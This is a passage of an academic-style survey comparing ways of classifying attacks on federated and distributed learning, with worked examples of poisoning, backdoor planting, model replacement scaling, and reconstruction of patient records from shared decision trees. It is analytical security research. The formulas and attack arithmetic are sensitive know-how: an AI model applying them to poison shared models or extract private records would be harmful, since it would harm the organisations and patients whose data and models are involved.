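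These positions can overlap, since one attacker might run the server and also control a client. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues call it "extra client-side knowledge" when a client can see other clients' data or labels, and "partial" knowledge when a defence hides some of what the attacker would usually know. For example, if a protocol reveals only the sum of the updates, the server can't see any single client's update. Their list of what the server knows includes the labels each client holds, but a FedAvg client doesn't send its labels, so the server would have to infer them.

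The table would look different for a data centre, where, as Avent and colleagues note, any machine can read any part of the dataset. A compromised machine can therefore compute gradients on the same data as the honest machines and predict roughly what they will send, even without access to their messages.

A federated client has white-box access to the model, but calling it "white-box" can mislead people about how realistic an attack is. Rosenberg and colleagues, who survey attacks on security products such as malware detectors, rate white-box attacks lower because they need an unreasonable amount of knowledge. This is reasonable when a vendor keeps its model secret, but a federated client is given the model to train. Shirvani, Ghasemshirazi and Beigzadeh (2024), in *Federated Learning*, write that dangerous attacks are impractical because they need white-box knowledge about the model, such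 as the aggregation method. But the aggregation method is not part of the model. A client may have every weight without knowing how the server combines updates, and some attacks need only the weights and the client's own data.

### Five items for a poisoning attack

Zhang and colleagues summarise the knowledge behind poisoning attacks under five headings: the training data, the training process, the honest clients' updates, the malicious clients' updates and the defence. The model has no heading of its own, presumably because every client receives it. Their entries for four attacks are:

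| Attack | Training data | Training process | Honest updates | Malicious updates | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flipping | No | No | No | No | No |
| A Little Is Enough | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fang attack | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model replacement | Yes | No | No | No | No |

In sign flipping, a malicious client multiplies its own update by a negative number, so an update of 1 might become −5. The attacker doesn't need to see the client's data. Baruch and colleagues allow for an attacker who controls only the connection between a client and the server, and such an attacker could flip the sign of an update in transit.

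In A Little Is Enough, the attacker needs to know the mean and spread of the honest updates to hide small shifts among them. The attacker doesn't need to know which defence is in use, because the same malicious values work against several defences.

The Fang attack, named after Minghong Fang, is tailored to a particular aggregation rule. In the version for Krum, the attacker first estimates whether each weight would rise or fall in an honest round. It then builds a model in which every weight moves the other way by an amount λ:

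crafted weight = current weight − λ · s

where s is +1 for a weight that would rise and −1 for one that would fall. The attacker runs Krum on its own machine to see whether Krum would choose the crafted model, and adjusts λ until it does. If no λ works, the attacker adds more crafted models, which count as close neighbours of one another. All this rehearsal requires knowing, or guessing, that the server uses Krum.

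Model replacement plants a backdoor by overwriting the shared model with one that the attacker has trained. Suppose the server averages n updates and multiplies the result by its own learning rate η. Near the end of training, honest updates are close to zero. If the attacker sends

(n/η) · (its own model − the current shared model)

the division by n and the multiplication by η cancel out, and the attacker's model becomes the shared one. For example, if n is 20, η is 1, the current weight is 3 and the attacker wants 5, it sends 20 · 2 = 40. The mean is 2, and the weight moves to 5.

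Replacement depends on n/η, which has no column in the table. An attacker who thinks there are 10 clients will send an update of 20 and move the model only to 4. One who thinks there are 40 will send 80 and overshoot to 7. Zhang and colleagues say in their text that clients typically don't know n or η and may have to estimate the factor by experiment. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues report that most experiments assume the attacker knows the number of clients. An attack can therefore have four crosses out of five in the table and still depend on a number that real clients typically don't know.

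A Little Is Enough has the same gap, since its formula for the largest safe shift depends on both the total number of clients and the number of malicious ones. With 12 malicious clients, the limit is 0.34 standard deviations if there are 50 clients in all, but only 0.14 if there are 100. An attacker who assumes 50 when there are 100 will therefore use a shift more than twice the safe size.

Two of the headings are also rather broad. "Honest updates" can mean the mean of all of them, which inner product manipulation uses, or a single client's update, which is enough for a mimic attack. "Training data" doesn't distinguish between reading data and changing them. Rosenberg and colleagues classify access to the training set separately from knowledge of the model, using four levels: none, reading, adding examples and modifying existing ones. For a federated system, one would also have to state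 whose data the attacker can reach.

### When the attacker estimates what it cannot see

Baruch and colleagues call A Little Is Enough the first non-omniscient attack applicable to distributed learning, but Zhang and colleagues list it among those "known as omniscient attacks". Each label fits its own paper's definition of omniscient. For Baruch and colleagues, an omniscient attacker knows the data of all other participants, and theirs uses only the data of the clients it controls. Zhang and colleagues use the term for attacks in which malicious clients "eavesdrop on benign ones or collude with others", and Baruch and colleagues' attacker makes its clients collude. Under Blanchard and colleagues' definition, which also requires knowledge of the aggregation rule, neither version of the attack needs an omniscient attacker.

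The attacker can get the mean and the standard deviation in two ways, which the labels don't distinguish. It can observe the honest updates, as Zhang and colleagues assume in their table, or it can estimate both figures from its own clients' data. The estimates will be poor if those clients aren't representative. For example, if a few hospitals in one city collude, their data may be a poor guide to patients elsewhere.

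The two methods also differ in precision. Suppose all clients' values for a weight come from the same normal distribution, and the attacker has 12 of the 50 clients. The mean of its 12 values will typically differ from the mean of the 38 honest ones by about 0.33 standard deviations, since √(1/12 + 1/38) ≈ 0.33. The largest safe shift is barely larger, at 0.34 standard deviations, so the malicious value will be on the wrong side of the honest mean for about 15 per cent of the weights. With 24 of the 50 clients, the typical error is 0.28 and the largest safe shift is 1.43, so this almost never happens. Seeing the honest updates therefore matters more to an attacker with few clients than to one with many.

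Zhang and colleagues' table marks the Fang attack as needing updates from honest clients, but in the Krum version they describe, the attacker estimates the direction of each weight from its own clients. They add that an attacker who doesn't know the aggregation rule can pick one at random. So two of the three ticks in the attack's row mark knowledge that would help the attacker but that it can replace with a guess. Experimenters have to decide whether to give the attacker this knowledge. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025) compares the Fang attack on handwritten digits with MPAF, an attack that needs no information from honest clients. The test deliberately gives the Fang attack an advantage by letting the attacker see local models. A reader who knew only the names of the two attacks could not tell that they had run with different knowledge.

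The same name can refer to attacks that require different knowledge. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues describe the Gaussian attack as white-box because it draws random values from a distribution fitted to the other clients' updates. Zhang and colleagues' Gaussian attack draws noise with a mean of zero and a variance the attacker chooses, so it needs no information from other clients.

Biggio and Roli's hat notation would remove most of this confusion. Each item in the table could be marked "observed", "estimated" or "not needed" instead of yes or no, with a note on how the attacker makes any estimate. A Little Is Enough would then have one row for observed honest updates and another for estimated ones. The second row would also require the updates of the attacker's own clients, and both would list the total number of clients.

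### Passive and active attackers

Shirvani and colleagues describe passive and active membership inference. The passive attacker is honest but curious, and infers information about the training data from how the model's weights change between rounds. The active attacker interferes with training by sending malicious updates designed to make other participants' training reveal more about their data.

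Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues define an active attacker as one who interferes to corrupt the model, and a passive attacker as one who seeks private information. These definitions leave out a client that interferes to steal data, so conduct and purpose are better classified separately.

An active attacker can also learn things that a passive one can't. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues say that attackers in practice estimate the number of clients by trying different scaling factors and studying the models the server returns. Suppose the honest updates are close to zero and a client sends ten times its own update. If the shared model then moves by half of the original, unscaled update, n/η must be 20, which is all the attacker needs to know for model replacement. If the model hardly moves, the server may be defending it with a median or some other robust rule. A bank that takes part in every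 round can use these results in the next one. A phone that takes part only once can't, unless the attacker also controls phones that the server selects later. A statement of knowledge should therefore give the attacker's starting point and the number of rounds in which it can learn more.

Reports of passive attacks also need to state what the attacker knows, and Zhang and colleagues' five headings, made for poisoning, don't cover these attacks. Du, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* that attacks which reconstruct data from gradients have worked under ideal settings and with auxiliary assumptions, but that their effect on practical systems has been studied less. For these attacks, the important details to state include what the attacker already knows about the labels, the batch size and the kind of data.

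### Knowledge of the defence

Rosenberg and colleagues use "transparent-box" for an attacker who has white-box knowledge and also knows the defence. This attacker can design an adaptive attack, one made to get past that particular defence. In federated learning, the term usefully distinguishes a client that knows only the model from one that also knows the aggregation rule. But it comes from work on single classifiers and doesn't cover whether the attacker can see other clients' updates. A dishonest consortium member who knows the rule may see only its own updates, while someone tapping the server's connections may see all the updates without knowing the rule.

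Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues consider it unrealistic for a client to know the aggregation rule. Their view is often plausible when the clients are phones, though the rule could leak. But ten hospitals that set up a training system together would probably agree on the rule in advance, so all of them would know it.

How much attacker knowledge a study should assume also depends on its purpose. An attack is more worrying if it succeeds with less knowledge, so a study of a new attack should assume as little as possible. Designers of a defence should instead test it against attackers who know exactly how it works.

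The main drawback of itemising what the attacker knows is the number of combinations. Five yes-or-no items give 32, and allowing a third answer, "estimated", gives 243, without counting items for the number of clients or the attacker's access to data. That is too many to use as classes, but such a list still works well for describing a single attack.

What an attacker can know also depends on how training is arranged. *Trusted AI in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) points out that attacks with the same purpose need different background knowledge in different kinds of distributed learning, because the participants exchange different messages. In vertical federated learning, where each client holds different features of the same people, the attacker described by Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues knows only the weights for its own features, so one cannot assume that a client knows the full model.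 The coordinator sees every client's gradients and partial outputs, as well as the error.

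## The case for classifying by learning model and by what participants exchange

Attackers in a distributed system work through the messages that participants exchange, and the contents of those messages depend on the model. Hospitals that train decision trees together exchange yes-or-no questions about patients and totals computed from the answers. Hospitals that train a neural network exchange long lists of weights. A curious hospital receives the whole shared model in both cases, so classifying by attacker knowledge would group the two cases together, even though the hospital needs different methods to recover other hospitals' records and recovers different amounts. On this view, a classification should start with the model and the messages, then consider the attacker's knowledge.

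### Three schemes

*SoK: Private Knowledge Sharing in Distributed Learning* (Supeksala, Ranbaduge and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed scheme, which sorts systems by training method into six families. Supervised learning uses labelled data, unsupervised learning uses unlabelled data, and semi-supervised learning uses a little labelled data and a lot of unlabelled data. Deep reinforcement learning proceeds by trial and error, and transfer learning reuses a model from one task for another. The sixth family is language models trained by many parties. An earlier version, *Private Knowledge Sharing in Distributed Learning* (Supeksala, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), had only the first four.

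Across these families the 2025 review identifies more than twenty "knowledge components" that participants share, in four groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Update information | Gradients, weights, batch size |
| Output information | Class scores before conversion to probabilities (logits), outputs of single layers |
| Parameter information | Distribution of parameters, the points at which a network is divided |
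| Reinforcement action information | Rewards, policy gradients, memory |

Supeksala and colleagues then rate how exposed each component is to each attack. The scale has five levels: critically exposed, significant risk, possible but harder to exploit, minor attack surface, and mostly resistant. They base the rating on whether an attacker can exploit the component directly, how hard it is to obtain or reverse-engineer, and how likely the attack is to succeed, judging by earlier experiments. For example, they rate gradients as highly exposed to gradient leakage because researchers have reconstructed training data from them, especially early in training. They use a second five-level scale for defences.

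The review acknowledges that its ratings are qualitative judgements. It gives no weights for the three criteria, so a component that is easy to exploit but hard to obtain could reasonably be placed at any of several levels. Language models get no rating because the reviewers found too little evidence and no standard threat models.

In *Trusted AI in Multi-agent Systems*, Ma, Li and colleagues classify systems by how far the clients process their data before sharing anything:

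| Level | What clients share | Example | Typical attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Data, often disguised | Chrome's noisy usage statistics | Corrupted examples, re-identifying people |
| 1 | Models | Federated learning | Poisoning, inference about the data |
| 2 | "Knowledge", meaning partly processed results | Split learning, data split by feature | Recovering labels, features or raw data |
| 3 | Final results only | Separately trained models that vote | False results, membership inference |

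Ma and colleagues find no fixed rule for how privacy and security change from level 0 to level 3, though raw data obviously reveal more than predictions do. Even results can reveal a lot. One attack they list at level 3 targeted a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces artificial examples and another learns to tell them from real ones. Membership inference succeeded 100 per cent of the time in the white-box setting and 80 per cent in the black-box setting, so the attacker's knowledge still matters within a level.

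Xie, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning*, classify attacks more simply, by where they start and what they damage. A data-to-model attack corrupts data to harm the model. In one example they cite, 4 per cent of clients changed the labels on pictures of clothing, and the model's recall on the targeted class (the share of that class's pictures that the model recognised) fell by 10 per cent. A model-to-model attack corrupts updates to stop training from converging, and a model-to-data attack uses updates to learn about private data. Composite attacks corrupt both data and updates. The names usefully indicate the kind of harm, but the scheme covers only federated learning in which all clients record the same features.

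### Support vector machines

A linear support vector machine separates two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, with a boundary w·x + b = 0. Here x is the list of an email's features, w holds one weight per feature, and b shifts the boundary. Zhang and Zhu (2020), in *Security of Distributed Machine Learning*, studied a version without a server. Each of V nodes has its own training data and sends its w and b to its neighbours. Together the nodes minimise

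½ Σᵥ ‖wᵥ‖² + V·C · Σᵥ Σₙ max(0, 1 − yₙ(wᵥ·xₙ + bᵥ))

subject to neighbours agreeing on w and b. The label yₙ is +1 or −1, and C sets how heavily errors count. The second term penalises any example that is on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it.

Zhang and Zhu model the attack as a game in which the attacker tries to maximise the quantity that the learner minimises. The attacker controls some nodes and may flip up to Q labels at each, but every flip subtracts from the attacker's objective. With six nodes and C = 1, consider an email with y = +1 and a score w·x + b of 2. Its penalty is max(0, 1 − 2) = 0. Flipping the label to −1 raises the penalty to 1 + 2 = 3, which adds 6 · 3 = 18 to the total. Flipping the label of an email with a score of 0.1 would add only 6 · (1.1 − 0.9) = 1.2. The attacker therefore does best to flip the examples that the model classifies most confidently.

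The cost per flip is the number of compromised nodes times a constant. With four compromised nodes, flipping the first email gains the attacker 18. The flip costs 0.04 if the constant is 0.01, but 20 if the constant is 5, which is more than the gain. When Zhang and Zhu tested these settings on artificial data, the attack had no effect at the higher cost. At the lower cost, error also rose at nodes the attacker had not touched, because they kept adjusting to their neighbours.

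The error rates on Spambase, a public collection of emails, depended on the network as well as the attack. Each network had 240 training examples in total.

| Network | No attack | Labels attacked | Data attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 nodes, 2 neighbours each | 11.6% | 32.3% | 42.2% |
| 6 nodes, all connected | 10.6% | 29.4% | 39.3% |
| 12 nodes, 2 neighbours each | 13.5% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The last figure is close to the 50 per cent that random guessing would give. Zhang and Zhu conclude that a network with fewer nodes and more connections is safer against an attacker who can control the whole system.

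The analysis of this label-flipping attack assumes that the attacker knows the learner's data, its algorithm and the shape of the network, in order to capture the full damage. In its equations, however, a compromised node chooses which labels to flip using only its own examples, its current boundary and a few constants. The shape of the network isn't needed for that choice, although it would help an attacker decide which nodes to take over, since well-connected ones are more vulnerable. Classifying the attack as requiring full knowledge therefore makes it look harder to carry out than it is.

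An attacker needs even less to attack the connections. Intercepting messages and adding random noise between 0 and 0.05 also raised the error, and once more than half the nodes or connections were compromised, the classifier did no better than random labelling. The training method may explain why so little noise is enough. Each node keeps a running total of its disagreements with its neighbours and uses that total to correct its boundary. The noise is never negative, so it doesn't cancel out over the rounds.

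### Decision trees

A decision tree sends each record through a series of questions, such as whether a patient is over 60, until the record reaches a leaf that holds a prediction. Gradient boosting trains many trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. It works well on tables of medical or financial data, and several widely used software packages include federated versions.

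Di Gennaro, De Lucia and colleagues (2025) showed in *TimberStrike* that a single honest-but-curious client can reconstruct other clients' records from the trees it receives. They knew of no earlier reconstruction attack on federated tree models where clients hold the same features for different people.

The attack begins with the first tree, where every record has the same starting prediction p, known as the base score. For a yes-or-no outcome, each record then contributes exactly p(1 − p) to a statistic H that the software stores for each leaf. The number of records in the leaf is therefore

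N = H / (p(1 − p))

The attacker can also work out the leaf's total gradient G from the value stored in the leaf, the learning rate η and a constant λ that limits how large leaf values become:

G = −(leaf value / η) · (H + λ)

The number of records with label 1 is then N·p − G.

In Di Gennaro and colleagues' example, one leaf holds patients over 60 with a body mass index above 29. The base score is 0.5, η is 0.3 and λ is 1. If H is 1 and the leaf value is −0.15, the number of patients in the leaf is 1/0.25 = 4. G is (0.15/0.3) · 2 = 1, so the number of patients with label 1 is 4 · 0.5 − 1 = 1. Using only arithmetic, the attacker obtains four partial records with an age range, a body mass index range and the correct mix of labels.

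Later trees narrow the ranges. For each tree, the attacker searches for the assignment of partial records to leaves that best reproduces the tree's stored totals. For example, a record assigned to a leaf for patients under 75 gets an upper limit on its age.

Di Gennaro and colleagues tested five systems with three clients, 100 trees and non-IID data. They measured the share of features the attack recovered, counting a number as correct if it was close enough (within about 17 units for blood glucose). The attack recovered 73 to 87 per cent of features on a stroke dataset and 54 to 73 per cent on a smaller diabetes dataset. Against one system, it reached 95.63 per cent on the stroke dataset's five most important features.

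Every reconstructed record may contain some errors, so a score of 73 per cent doesn't mean that the attacker recovered 73 per cent of the patients' records. Most of the stroke features are categories, which are easier to match than exact measurements. Fewer than 5 per cent of the original records were stroke cases, so the experimenters added artificial ones to balance the classes. If they balanced the classes fully, nearly half the records were artificial.

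The five systems all trained the same kind of model, but what an attacker could learn depended on the type of message they exchanged. Three of them pass on individual clients' trees, so the attacker can single out one victim's data. The other two add up the clients' statistics first, so the attacker can reconstruct the pooled dataset but can't tell which client a record came from. Pooling did little to protect the records themselves. In one of these two systems, raising the number of clients from 3 to 30 reduced reconstruction accuracy only slightly.

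Encrypting updates or hiding them from the server doesn't help either, because the attacker is a client and receives the finished trees like every other client. Differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise, reduces the leak but makes the model much worse. On the diabetes data, the strictest setting cut the share of features recovered from 73 to 54 per cent. It also cut the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, from 0.81 to 0.61, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Under that setting, the first stage alone recovered 60 per cent, so an attacker would do better to stop after the first tree.

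### Graph networks

A graph neural network takes as input a set of nodes and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In ordinary federated training, the clients exchange weights, as they would for an image classifier. But backdoors behave differently because the data is different.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *More is Better (Mostly)*, planted backdoors by poisoning training data. The attacker generates a small random graph as the trigger. In a fifth of its training graphs, it picks nodes at random, replaces the links between them with the trigger's, and changes the graph's label to the one it wants. One malicious client uses a large trigger in the centralised version of the attack, while several clients each use a piece of it in the distributed version. The attacker needs to know only the data of the clients it controls, although Xu and colleagues also assume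 that every client knows the number of participants and the aggregation rule.

With two malicious clients out of five, the distributed attack's success rate was 17.54 percentage points higher than the centralised attack's, for one type of network trained on a dataset of molecules. With three malicious clients, the gap was 20.65 points. But the distributed attack also had two or three poisoned clients instead of one, and therefore more poisoned data. The comparison shows that controlling more clients helps, but it can't separate this effect from any benefit of splitting the trigger.

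When Xu and colleagues raised the number of clients from 5 to 10 and then 20, using artificial graphs in ten classes, the centralised attack's success rate fell sharply because it still had only one malicious client. The distributed attack's success rate held steady because its malicious fraction stayed the same. They then trained three types of network with 100 clients and a malicious fraction of only 5 to 20 per cent. Even with 20 malicious clients, the distributed attack succeeded only 20 per cent of the time against one type, 8 per cent against another and 2 per cent against the third. Random guessing among ten classes would produce the attacker's label about 10 per cent of the time, so only the first result is evidence of a working backdoor.

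Graphs also differed from images in how models responded to part of a trigger. In earlier work on images, a model trained with a square trigger in the corner of the picture responded much less to one of the square's four parts than to the whole. In most of Xu and colleagues' tests on graphs, a single piece of the trigger worked about as well as the whole. They attribute this to the lack of fixed positions in a graph. The pieces of an image trigger are always next to each other, so the model learns them as one pattern, while the pieces of a graph trigger land in random places, so the model learns each one separately. An attacker can then activate the backdoor with a smaller change to the input.

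Defences designed for images may also fail. FoolsGold, for example, gives less weight to clients whose updates look alike, on the assumption that colluding clients share a goal. Clients with different graph triggers may not send similar updates, and the defence had a negligible effect on both molecular datasets. Researchers have since looked for stronger guarantees, as in *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (2024).

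### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. It learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earn high rewards. Agents that learn together may exchange policy weights or gradients, as other federated clients do, but some designs exchange raw experience instead. In IMPALA, which Supeksala and colleagues describe, workers send records of states, actions and rewards to a central learner, so a dishonest worker could invent them.

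An attacker can change an agent's behaviour directly through its rewards. Xie, Hu and colleagues describe local environment poisoning, an attack on federated reinforcement learning in which a malicious client trains its agent on fake rewards chosen to make the shared policy worse. In a simple case, five clients each estimate the average reward of two actions, A and B, and the server takes the mean. Four honest clients report 1.0 for A and 0.6 for B. The fifth, trained on fake rewards, reports 1.0 for A and 3.0 for B. The mean for B is then (4 · 0.6 + 3.0)/5 = 1.08, so the shared policy prefers B and loses an average of 0.4 each time it acts. Taking the median instead would have kept the estimate for B at 0.6.

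The attacker can also change what the agent observes, the actions it carries out, or the environment. Ma and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose policy fails after someone alters the road surface. If this happened during federated training, the client would run the correct software and accurately report what it had learned. There would be no false data or false update to detect, because the attacker would have changed the environment that produced the data.

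In reinforcement learning, a privacy attack may aim to reveal how the environment responds to actions, or what the agent will do next, rather than training records. One method is to train a substitute agent that imitates the target, then study the substitute.

The evidence for distributed systems is thin. Most of the attacks in Ma and colleagues' survey act on one agent and its environment, and their success doesn't show how much harm would remain after a server averaged that agent with many honest ones. The survey's table also gives results in words, for example that one attack predicts an agent's actions "with high accuracy". Another attack counts as black-box although it requires the sets of possible states and actions, the distribution of starting states and the reward function.

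### Split learning and data split by feature

In split learning, intermediate values cross the cut in one direction and gradients in the other, and each can expose a different secret.

The values a client sends to the server can expose its raw data. Ma and colleagues cite a study in which the inputs could be reconstructed from these values even after two or three convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns). Putting more layers on the client's side reduced the leak, except in the channels most closely correlated with the input. Strong differential privacy also reduced it, but lowered the model's accuracy.

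A dishonest server could interfere with training as well as watch it. The client uses the returned gradients to update its own layers and can't easily check them, so the server could send gradients that gradually train those layers to produce outputs the server can turn back into inputs. Blanchard and colleagues' Byzantine client can't manipulate other clients' private layers in this way, so threat models designed for federated learning would not cover this attack.

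The gradients that come back can expose labels, which matters when the labels belong to the server's side. Suppose the model predicts whether someone has a disease, p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a sick person and 0 for a healthy one. With the usual loss function, the gradient at the cut is

(p − y) · ∂s/∂a

where a stands for the values the client sent and s for the score that the server converts into p. If the disease is rare, the model may at first predict about 0.05 for everyone. The first factor is then 0.05 for a healthy person and −0.95 for a sick one. If the second factor is of similar size for both, the sick person's gradient is 19 times as long, and the client can read off the labels by measuring lengths. It doesn't need to know anything about the server's layers.

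One defence that Ma and colleagues describe adds noise so that the gradients of both classes have the same expected length. Direction can also reveal the class. If the server's part of the model is a single linear layer, the gradients of the two classes point in exactly opposite directions, so the noise has to hide the direction as well.

Vertical federated learning has a similar weakness. A passive party never receives the labels, but it trains its part of the model on gradients derived from them, so that part learns to separate the classes. A shop that trained with a bank might add a final layer to its part, fit it on a few customers it knows to have defaulted, and estimate how likely its other customers are to default. According to Ma and colleagues, such an attack can also infer labels for people outside the training data.

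The bank can also attack the shop. Suppose a finished model calculates its score as 2a + 4b − 1, where a is the bank's feature and b the shop's, and converts it into a probability with the logistic function. The bank sees a prediction of 0.731, which corresponds to a score of 1. If a is 0.2, then 0.4 + 4b − 1 = 1, so b must be 0.4. One equation isn't enough to find several unknown features, but the bank can use many predictions to learn how the shop's features vary with its own, as in the feature inference attack that Ma and colleagues describe.

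For tree models, an attacker may need only the order of the values, not the values themselves. A question such as "is income above 30,000?" just splits customers into two groups, so knowing their order by income is almost as good as knowing their incomes. Ma and colleagues report that partial orders stolen from another party were enough to train a substitute model as effective as one trained on the raw data. Their table of attacks on split and feature-split learning gives no success rates, so it can't be used to rank these attacks by severity.

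### What the messages explain

All four attacks in that table are classified by attacker knowledge as black-box, yet one recovers labels and another recovers images. This difference comes from the direction of the message, not from the attacker's knowledge, since gradients computed from labels travel one way and values computed from features travel the other.

The messages also determine which defences can be used. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all need a set of comparable updates from different clients, which split learning with one client and one server doesn't provide. In one of the tree systems that Di Gennaro and colleagues attacked, the server adds each client's tree to the model instead of averaging the trees. A malicious client could submit a tree with extreme predictions. Honest clients would try to correct it with later trees, but the server would have nothing to take a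 median of. The theorems about the fraction of malicious clients don't apply to such a system without further work.

Whether a privacy defence works also depends on who receives the information. Hiding individual updates from the server is useful if the server is the attacker, but it had no effect on an attacking client that read the finished trees. Both attackers were honest but curious, so knowing that alone would not have been enough to predict the difference.

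### Where the schemes break down

A single rating for each component can't show how much the result varies. Di Gennaro and colleagues attacked the same kind of model in every test and recovered between 54 and 87 per cent of the features, depending on the dataset, the software and the depth of the trees. A rating of "significant risk" would fit that whole range, so it wouldn't help anyone choose between the five systems. Supeksala and colleagues do consider earlier experiments, but they don't tie their five levels to stated success rates, so a new measurement can't confirm or refute a rating.

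The review's families also don't match the differences that matter to an attacker. They divide systems first by training method and then by architecture, so GANs appear under both unsupervised and semi-supervised learning. Support vector machines, decision trees and graph networks have no family of their own. The families use different names for similar threats, so a reader comparing them would mistake differences in vocabulary for differences in risk. Gradient leakage is listed as a threat to supervised, semi-supervised and reinforcement learning but not to unsupervised learning, where studying gradients to estimate the data is called "feature estimation". Under transfer learning, the corresponding threat is "data leakage". The review cites the same 2019 paper on reconstructing data from gradients for both gradient leakage and data leakage.

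The four groups of components have similar problems. The group called "reinforcement action information" includes the internal state of a sequence-processing network, and the mean and variance that some autoencoders (networks that compress data) use to encode their inputs. Neither has anything to do with rewards or actions. The review also treats federated learning as distinct from ordinary distributed learning, yet includes federated systems among its examples.

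Ma and colleagues classify learning models by architecture more often than by training method, but not consistently. The "learning model" column in their tables contains network designs, reinforcement learning algorithms, split learning and, in one case, a simulation of street traffic. Some of their labels for attacker knowledge are also doubtful. They define a black-box attacker as one with no knowledge of the model, but apply the label to the feature inference attack, whose attacker controls the trained model.

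Sorting by source and target avoids the question of families but raises others. Xie, Hu and colleagues count it as a data-to-model attack when a client overstates how many examples it has so that the server gives its update more weight, even though the client has changed only a number in its message and none of its data. They also define backdoors as composite attacks that corrupt both data and updates, but Xu and colleagues planted theirs through data alone. In another attack that Xie, Hu and colleagues classify as data-to-model, two clients pass secret messages to each other through small changes in the model's predictions, without aiming to harm the model.

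Most of these faults come from trying to give each attack one place in a short list. It would be more useful to record what the message contains, who receives it, and whether the recipient sees each client's message or only a total. The entry for TimberStrike would say that every client receives split points and leaf totals, separately for each client in three systems and pooled in two. An operator could check these facts in the software's documentation without deciding whether gradient-boosted trees belong with supervised learning or in their own family.

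## The case for judging attacks by what deployed systems allow

An attack that works in an experiment may need more clients than anyone could control, or access that real attackers don't have. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that most research on untargeted poisoning has this problem. The leading attacks of the time assumed control of up to 25 per cent of clients. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25 per cent would be 250 million phones. On this view, a classification should first remove the attacks that could not happen in a deployed system, then sort the rest.

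### Which threat models survive

Shejwalkar and colleagues describe an attacker by seven two-way choices:

| Dimension | Choices |
|---|---|
| Objective | Evade detection or disrupt the service; affect some inputs or nearly all; cause one particular wrong answer or any |
| Knowledge | See the model or not; see every client's data or only that of compromised clients |
| Capability | Poison updates or only data; act throughout training or once at the start |

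Seven such choices give 128 combinations. The paper considers only untargeted attacks, which settles the three choices about objectives, and assumes that no attacker can read every client's data. That leaves eight combinations, of which it keeps two:

| Combination | Number | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoning without seeing the model | 2 | Impossible, because anyone who can rewrite a device's updates can also read its model |
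| White-box data poisoning, or white-box model poisoning only at the start | 3 | Pointless, because the same attacker could poison updates throughout training |
| Data poisoning throughout training without seeing the model | 1 | Impractical, because the attacker can't adapt the data to a model it can't see |
| Data poisoning at the start without seeing the model | 1 | Kept |
| White-box model poisoning throughout training | 1 | Kept |

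In federated learning, an attacker may be unable to see the model even though the server sends the weights to every selected client. The person who supplies a phone's data doesn't necessarily have access to the app's files. For example, someone can type nonsense into a keyboard without ever seeing the weights. Querying the keyboard doesn't reveal the model in training either, because a different model suggests the words.

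The "pointless" verdict is less convincing for a small consortium. A data manager at a hospital might see each round's model but be unable to change the training software. That person could carry out white-box data poisoning but not the stronger attack.

### What the fractions mean in a large system

The paper caps compromised clients at 0.1 per cent for data poisoning and 0.01 per cent for model poisoning, while earlier studies of untargeted attacks had used 20 to 50 per cent. The cap for model poisoning is lower because breaking into devices is difficult. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, or rent a network of hijacked ones. Either way, the attacker must evade anti-malware checks and keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. Someone with that much access could make money more directly by stealing bank logins.

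Suppose a system has ten million devices, and the server draws 300 at random in each round. If a fraction p of the devices are malicious, the chance of drawing at least one is 1 − (1 − p)³⁰⁰.

| Malicious fraction | Devices | Cost at $25 each | Average number per round | Rounds with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000,000 | $50 million | 60 | Practically all |
| 1% | 100,000 | $2.5 million | 3 | 95% |
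| 0.1% | 10,000 | $250,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | $25,000 | 0.03 | 3% |

The table supports the realists' objection to 20 per cent, but hardware costs alone don't justify a ceiling of 0.01 per cent. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that a company might poison a competitor's model, and such a company could afford $250,000. The ceilings come from surveys and a discussion among experts at a Google workshop in 2020, not from a count of compromised phones.

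Random sampling also protects a single round much better than a whole training run. If 0.01 per cent of clients were malicious, they would still appear in about 30 of 1,000 rounds. The damage they do in those rounds depends on the aggregation rule.

### The experiments of 2022

Shejwalkar and colleagues trained models on handwritten characters (FEMNIST, 34,000 clients), small photographs (CIFAR10, 1,000 clients) and shopping records (Purchase, 5,000 clients). The server drew 25 or 50 clients per round. Besides existing attacks, they tested two stronger ones of their own. The first flips the labels on large amounts of data. The second trains the model to make more errors, then scales the resulting update to get past the aggregation rule.

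The introduction gives these accuracies under the plain mean:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

For FEMNIST, the results section gives different losses: about 5 points from data poisoning and 2 from model poisoning.

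The paper concludes that even the plain mean is "highly robust" in practice. That conclusion is too strong by the paper's own standard, because the paper also says that a fall from 85 per cent to between 78 and 82 would matter to a provider, and two of the losses in the table are larger than that.

The accuracies are also the highest the model reached in any round. Under the plain mean, a single malicious client can stop further learning. With 50 clients per round and 0.01 per cent malicious, the first malicious client would be selected after about 200 rounds on average, and FEMNIST training lasted 500. The table may therefore largely show how much the model had learned before the attack began. That is a reasonable measure if the operator tests every round's model and keeps the best, but not if it releases the last one. The CIFAR10 figure is even harder to interpret because 0.01 per cent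 of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

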